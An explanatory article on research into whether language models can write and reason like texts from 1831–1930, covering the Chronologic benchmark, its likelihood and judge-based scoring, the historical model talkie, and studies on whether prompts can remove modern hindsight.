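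Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, had models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They told GPT-4o the date of the text and gave it either one or 20 examples. They also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from the period. Finally, they trained GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters, from scratch on books from 1880 to 1914.

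The researchers then estimated when each continuation was written, using an encoder they had fine-tuned to date American texts. They compared the distribution of these dates with that of genuine passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.310 for GPT-4o with one example and 0.350 with 20, and the estimated dates of its prose peaked in the 21st century. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914 and 0.002 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

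Such a classifier probably relies on coarse features of style and can miss errors of fact or attitude, so the researchers also had three experts judge whether the models' answers were plausible for 1914. The models answered questions based on 250 passages about subjects that readers now understand differently. One passage describes Alsace as part of Germany. Another imagines a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, which a writer in 1913 could do because nobody had yet photographed a world without an atmosphere.

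The experts accepted 48% of the answers from GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. But they found the task very hard, and the agreement between them was only 0.554 (kappa). They often had to look up what people knew in 1914, or decide how ethnocentric a writer of that year would have been. They didn't rate any genuine passages, so it is unclear how far 80% falls short of the rate at which they would accept those.

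A second test fixed this by asking new experts to pick the genuine answer to each question from four unlabelled ones. They chose the period text 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model 30%, GPT-4o 10% and GPT-4o-mini 4%. If they had been unable to tell the fine-tuned model from the period text, they would have picked each about 43% of the time. Fine-tuning on some 200 passages, which cost $29.50, therefore made the imitation much better but not good enough to pass as genuine.

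### Questions with a stated context

*Chronologic*, which the same three researchers and four others published in September 2026, tests newer models on a wider range of tasks. Its 866 questions about the years 1831 to 1930 draw on sources including diaries, trial records, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books published in Bombay, Peking and Tokyo.

| Task | Questions | Example |
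|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in a passage | 315 | A missing clause in a 1910 book about Argentina |
| Supply a topic sentence | 44 | The removed opening of a paragraph |
| Write a short passage | 158 | What a theosophical magazine might have said in 1903 about the soul after death |
| Write dialogue | 115 | A speech for an arrogant character in an 1892 novel about Alaska |
| Give a fact or definition | 94 | The title Philip V held before he became king of Spain |
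| Draw a conclusion | 78 | The force needed to move part of a lathe, from an 1895 textbook |
| Decline to answer | 62 | The advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio book |

The right answer to the last question is "insufficient information", because ferrite rod antennas did not exist until the 1940s. Underwood and colleagues group the first two tasks as gap-filling, the next two as generation and the last three as knowledge.

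Each question states a context. Most factual questions give only a date and a country, for example by specifying an American encyclopedia of 1897. Others describe a particular book and its author. One asks how central Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist writing in 1922, thought the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. Basu gave the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers is genuine period prose, a passage from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay.

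### Two ways to score a model

Likelihood scoring measures the probability per token that a model gives to the authentic answer and to three to seven wrong ones. The model is right if the authentic answer is the most probable. The model doesn't have to write anything, but researchers need access to its probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

In free writing, the model composes its own answer and another model judges it. For 520 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with the authentic one, both unlabeled, and passes the model's answer if it is at least as good. When Underwood and colleagues checked this judge on answers of known quality, it accepted 2.7% of the wrong ones and rejected an estimated 4.2% of the right ones.

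The other 346 questions, including all those on generation, need finer judgements. Whether a Quaker magazine of the 1860s could have printed a certain opinion is a matter of degree, so the judge, here Claude Sonnet 5, makes a series of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, turns the results into a strength θ for each answer:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

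Suppose two reference answers have strengths of 1 and −1, and the judge compares a new answer twice with each. The new answer wins once against the stronger reference and twice against the weaker, for three wins in total. Its strength, θ, is the value at which the formula also predicts three wins. At θ = 1.35, the new answer has a 59% chance of beating the stronger reference and a 91% chance of beating the weaker, so over two comparisons with each it is expected to win 1.17 + 1.83 = 3.00 times.

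An answer that won every comparison would have infinite strength under this rule. Underwood and colleagues prevent this by adding a mild assumption that strengths are moderate.

One real question calls for three sentences by an American army engineer of 1861 on whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. The two authentic answers have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. An imitation by Claude Opus 5 has a strength of 1.34, just below the weaker authentic answer. Claude Sonnet 5 may favour prose by a related model, but the human editors had also marked this imitation as partly acceptable.

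GPT-4o wrote that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Its answer beat two passages from other military texts but lost to both imitations by language models, which gave it a strength of −1.65. The judge doesn't record its reasons, but its instructions for this question warn against answers that predict too confidently that rifled guns will win.

In the final step, Underwood and colleagues convert strengths into scores from 0 to 1, set so that an answer as strong as the average authentic one scores 0.90. GPT-4o's answer had a strength 4.5 below the average of the two authentic answers and scored 0.16.

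### A historical model leads on one score and trails on the other

Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, had the best overall likelihood score of the seven open models tested, but it did badly in free writing. The free-writing test also covered commercial models, but a comparison with Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern open model in both tests, shows that the added competition isn't the only reason for Talkie's poor result.

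| | Talkie, base | Talkie, instruction-tuned | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling, likelihood | 39.5 | 37.4 | 10.8 |
| Gap-filling, free writing | 1.5 | 6.3 | 19.1 |
| Knowledge, likelihood | 44.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| Knowledge, free writing | 20.3 | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Generation, likelihood | 24.9 | 23.8 | 8.8 |
| Generation, free writing | 12.6 | 32.9 | 20.2 |

The rows use different scales, but the order of the models within each row is informative. On gap-filling, talkie is far ahead by likelihood but behind in free writing. On generation, the instruction-tuned talkie beats Qwen on both measures. The reversal on gap-filling is therefore largely due to difficulty following instructions. Talkie assigns the authentic clause a higher probability than the wrong ones, but when it has to write a clause for a marked gap, it often fails to do the task.

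Qwen, the modern model, has low likelihood scores for a different reason. On gap-filling and generation, it scores below the 13% to 25% expected from guessing because many of the wrong answers are in modern English. A modern model assigns these a higher probability than the authentic prose, whatever their content.

Most of talkie's lead on gap-filling can be explained without assuming that it was trained on the benchmark's books. When Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen 2.5 7B on 119 old books outside the benchmark, its gap-filling score rose from 8.6 to 36.2. Its generation score rose only from 9.5 to 14.9, still well below talkie's 24.9.

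In free writing, the large commercial models lead by a wide margin.

| Model | Gap-filling | Knowledge | Generation | Date fidelity | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 65.0 | 26.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 62.7 | 53.8 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 98.2 | 60.9 | 76.7 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 94.4 | 66.6 | 94.8 | 24.0 |
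| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 68.0 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 96.1 | 71.4 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 22.6 | 32.9 | 87.7 | 32.1 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 on gap-filling and 96.1 on knowledge, but no model beat GPT-5.6's 71.7 on generation. The best generation score has nearly tripled since GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-6 Astra did not raise it further, but comparing two models is not enough to tell whether progress has stalled.

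Underwood and colleagues think the two scores suit different uses. A teacher who wants a chatbot for students needs a model that can write one plausible answer. A historian of manners might want to see how the probability of a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the stated decade, country or genre. That requires reliable probabilities, and Underwood and colleagues don't think any model they tested, including talkie, is good enough.

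### Wrong contexts and rejected answers

To test whether the stated contexts matter, Underwood and colleagues shuffled them, so that GPT-5.4 got each question with another question's context. Its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 on generation, from 93.1 to 85.9 on knowledge and from 89.9 to 83.7 on gap-filling. The model evidently uses the context, most of all where the answer depends on a particular author's outlook. But its generation score with the wrong context was still higher than GPT-4.1's with the right one, so a large part of that score must come from information in the question itself, such as its subject.

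Models are better at recognising good period prose than at writing it. Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored below 0.5 and asked the model that wrote each one to choose between it and the authentic answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before replying, chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark therefore doesn't use multiple choice, which would make the models look better at period writing than they are.

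The test included only answers that another model had already marked as weak, so their faults may have been unusually easy to see. A model may also reject its answer because it detects machine-written prose, even if it has learned little about the period.

Strong models can sometimes name the fault, though. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 saw four sentences about sleeves and had to find the two that didn't come from American ladies' magazines of the 1870s. It picked out a machine-written sentence because the sentence named no fabric or type of sleeve, details a reader of the time would have needed to order the sleeve from a dressmaker. It used terms such as "gros de Naples", a silk, to identify the other as British and about 40 years too early. Both choices were right, but a single published example doesn't show how often such explanations are correct.

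### The right decade in the wrong voice

The table's last two columns come from encoders trained to judge style. One estimates the date of a passage, and the score compares its estimates for a model's answers with those for genuine passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date. The other estimates whether a person or a language model wrote the passage. A score of 100 means a model's answers are indistinguishable from period prose on that measure.

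GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 for date and 23.7 for authenticity. Its prose fits the right decade but still reads like a language model's. According to Underwood and colleagues, recent models exaggerate the ways old prose differs from modern norms. When the models imitate 19th-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where the setting doesn't call for it, and women become implausibly pious. An answer can also be too neat. The editors objected that Claude Opus 5's passage on coastal guns condensed the engineer's whole argument into one ideal paragraph.

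Underwood and colleagues advise giving the authenticity score little weight. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples raised it from 11.9 to 88.4 but lowered the gap-filling score from 65.6 to 38.9. Talkie's low authenticity score of 32.1 is also hard to interpret, because the encoder's training examples of machine-written prose included some by talkie. The encoder may therefore have learned to recognise talkie's style even where it isn't modern.

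Talkie is only fairly good at matching a given date, and its answers sound 12.6 years too modern on average. Its training text covers the whole century, probably with more from the later decades, and nothing in that training requires it to distinguish the decades. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked talkie 100 times what year it was and got a median answer of about 1860. When asked who was president, it sometimes named Herbert Hoover and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861.

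### How far to trust the generation score

Underwood and colleagues asked six people to choose the better answer in 90 pairs. People agreed with each other 66.7% of the time, and the scoring system agreed with them 68.9% of the time. These rates are similar, and both are fairly low. A lead of 10 points on generation means a reader would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 55% of the time. Gaps of less than 11 points are not statistically significant, so GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and even Gemini 3.7 Flash could be equally good.

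The judge does more than reward old-fashioned prose. Genuine passages from other sources beat the models' answers only 20% of the time, because they didn't fit the stated context. Both judges are Claude models, which might favour writing like their own, so the tables include no models from Anthropic, Claude's developer.

The researchers adjusted the generation scores so that an answer as strong as the average authentic one would score 0.90. Without the adjustment, it would have scored between 0.33 and 0.65. They chose 0.90 to make the scale comparable with the other tasks, but this leaves generation with a practical ceiling of about 90 points, compared with 100 for knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's 25-point gap between the two therefore overstates how much worse it is at generation, perhaps by as much as 10 points.

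Nobody has measured how well people do on the benchmark. A novelist or a specialist in the period might score above 71.7 or well below it. The questions cover only English, about two thirds come from 1881 to 1930, and published writing mostly reflects the experience of educated people, so a model with a perfect score might still be a poor guide to what a labourer thought in 1850.

### Does knowing what came later help?

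Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that can reason about how the past differs from the present, rather than from models that have no information about the present. They draw on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued that people understand the past by relating it to their own outlook. A historical chatbot also has to talk with people living now, and no text from 1914 contains an example of such a conversation.

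Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue the opposite in *History LLMs*, saying that modern models "cannot forget" and that no prompt can fully remove hindsight. A model asked about the Munich Agreement of 1938 has learned about the war that followed, as has any historian. Göttlich and colleagues therefore train their own models, called Ranke-4B, only on text from before fixed dates. *TimeCapsule* (2026) states the requirement more strongly, saying that the model must be "structurally incapable of knowing the present". *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) likewise distinguishes limits that come from a model's training from limits that the model acts out.

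Experiments support the claim that a prompt doesn't remove later knowledge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models succeeded on about 82.5% of direct factual questions and 70% of words with newer meanings, but on only 19.2% of questions that depended on a later event without mentioning it. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 did much better on such questions, succeeding on about 71% and 51% of them respectively.

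Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found the opposite for reasoning models. They told nine models to forecast events using only what was known before 2023. The models forecast events from before their training cutoffs much better than later events, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. The remaining gap was larger for the reasoning models, although nearly all their written reasoning kept to the 2023 limit.

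The later events could simply have been harder to forecast. To check, Li, Wang and colleagues compared two models on questions from late 2024, which fell before one model's cutoff and after the other's. The model whose training data could have included the outcomes had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for the other, though the two did about equally well on events after both cutoffs.

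The two results for reasoning models are compatible because the tasks differ. A model can work out that people in 2018 expected the Olympics in 2020 and give that answer. But when it has to estimate how likely an event was, knowledge of the outcome can shift the estimate without appearing in its reasoning.

Hindsight can affect even verb tense. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* gave models a target year in the prompt, then checked whether they continued phrases such as "In 1960 there" with a past or a future verb. The prompt changed the models' stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. The paper mostly covers small open models, so the largest models might adapt better.

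But historical models don't give direct access to the past either. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticises talkie's chat page for presenting the model as "an LM from 1930", as if users were talking to somebody from that year. The last stage of talkie's training used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, and Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. Breen points out that the etiquette manuals used to teach talkie to converse give it the manner of a late Victorian parlour. A model that learned to converse from court records might sound completely different.

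Hindsight would ruin a test of whether people in 1913 could have foreseen a world war, but it may help a model avoid anachronisms when writing a letter from that year. *Chronologic* can't show whether hindsight helps with writing, because its leading models are also much larger than talkie and far better at following instructions. Talkie's web-trained twin would allow a fairer comparison, but so far it has only a likelihood score. Researchers could give the twin the same conversational training as talkie and then have both models write answers to the same questions.
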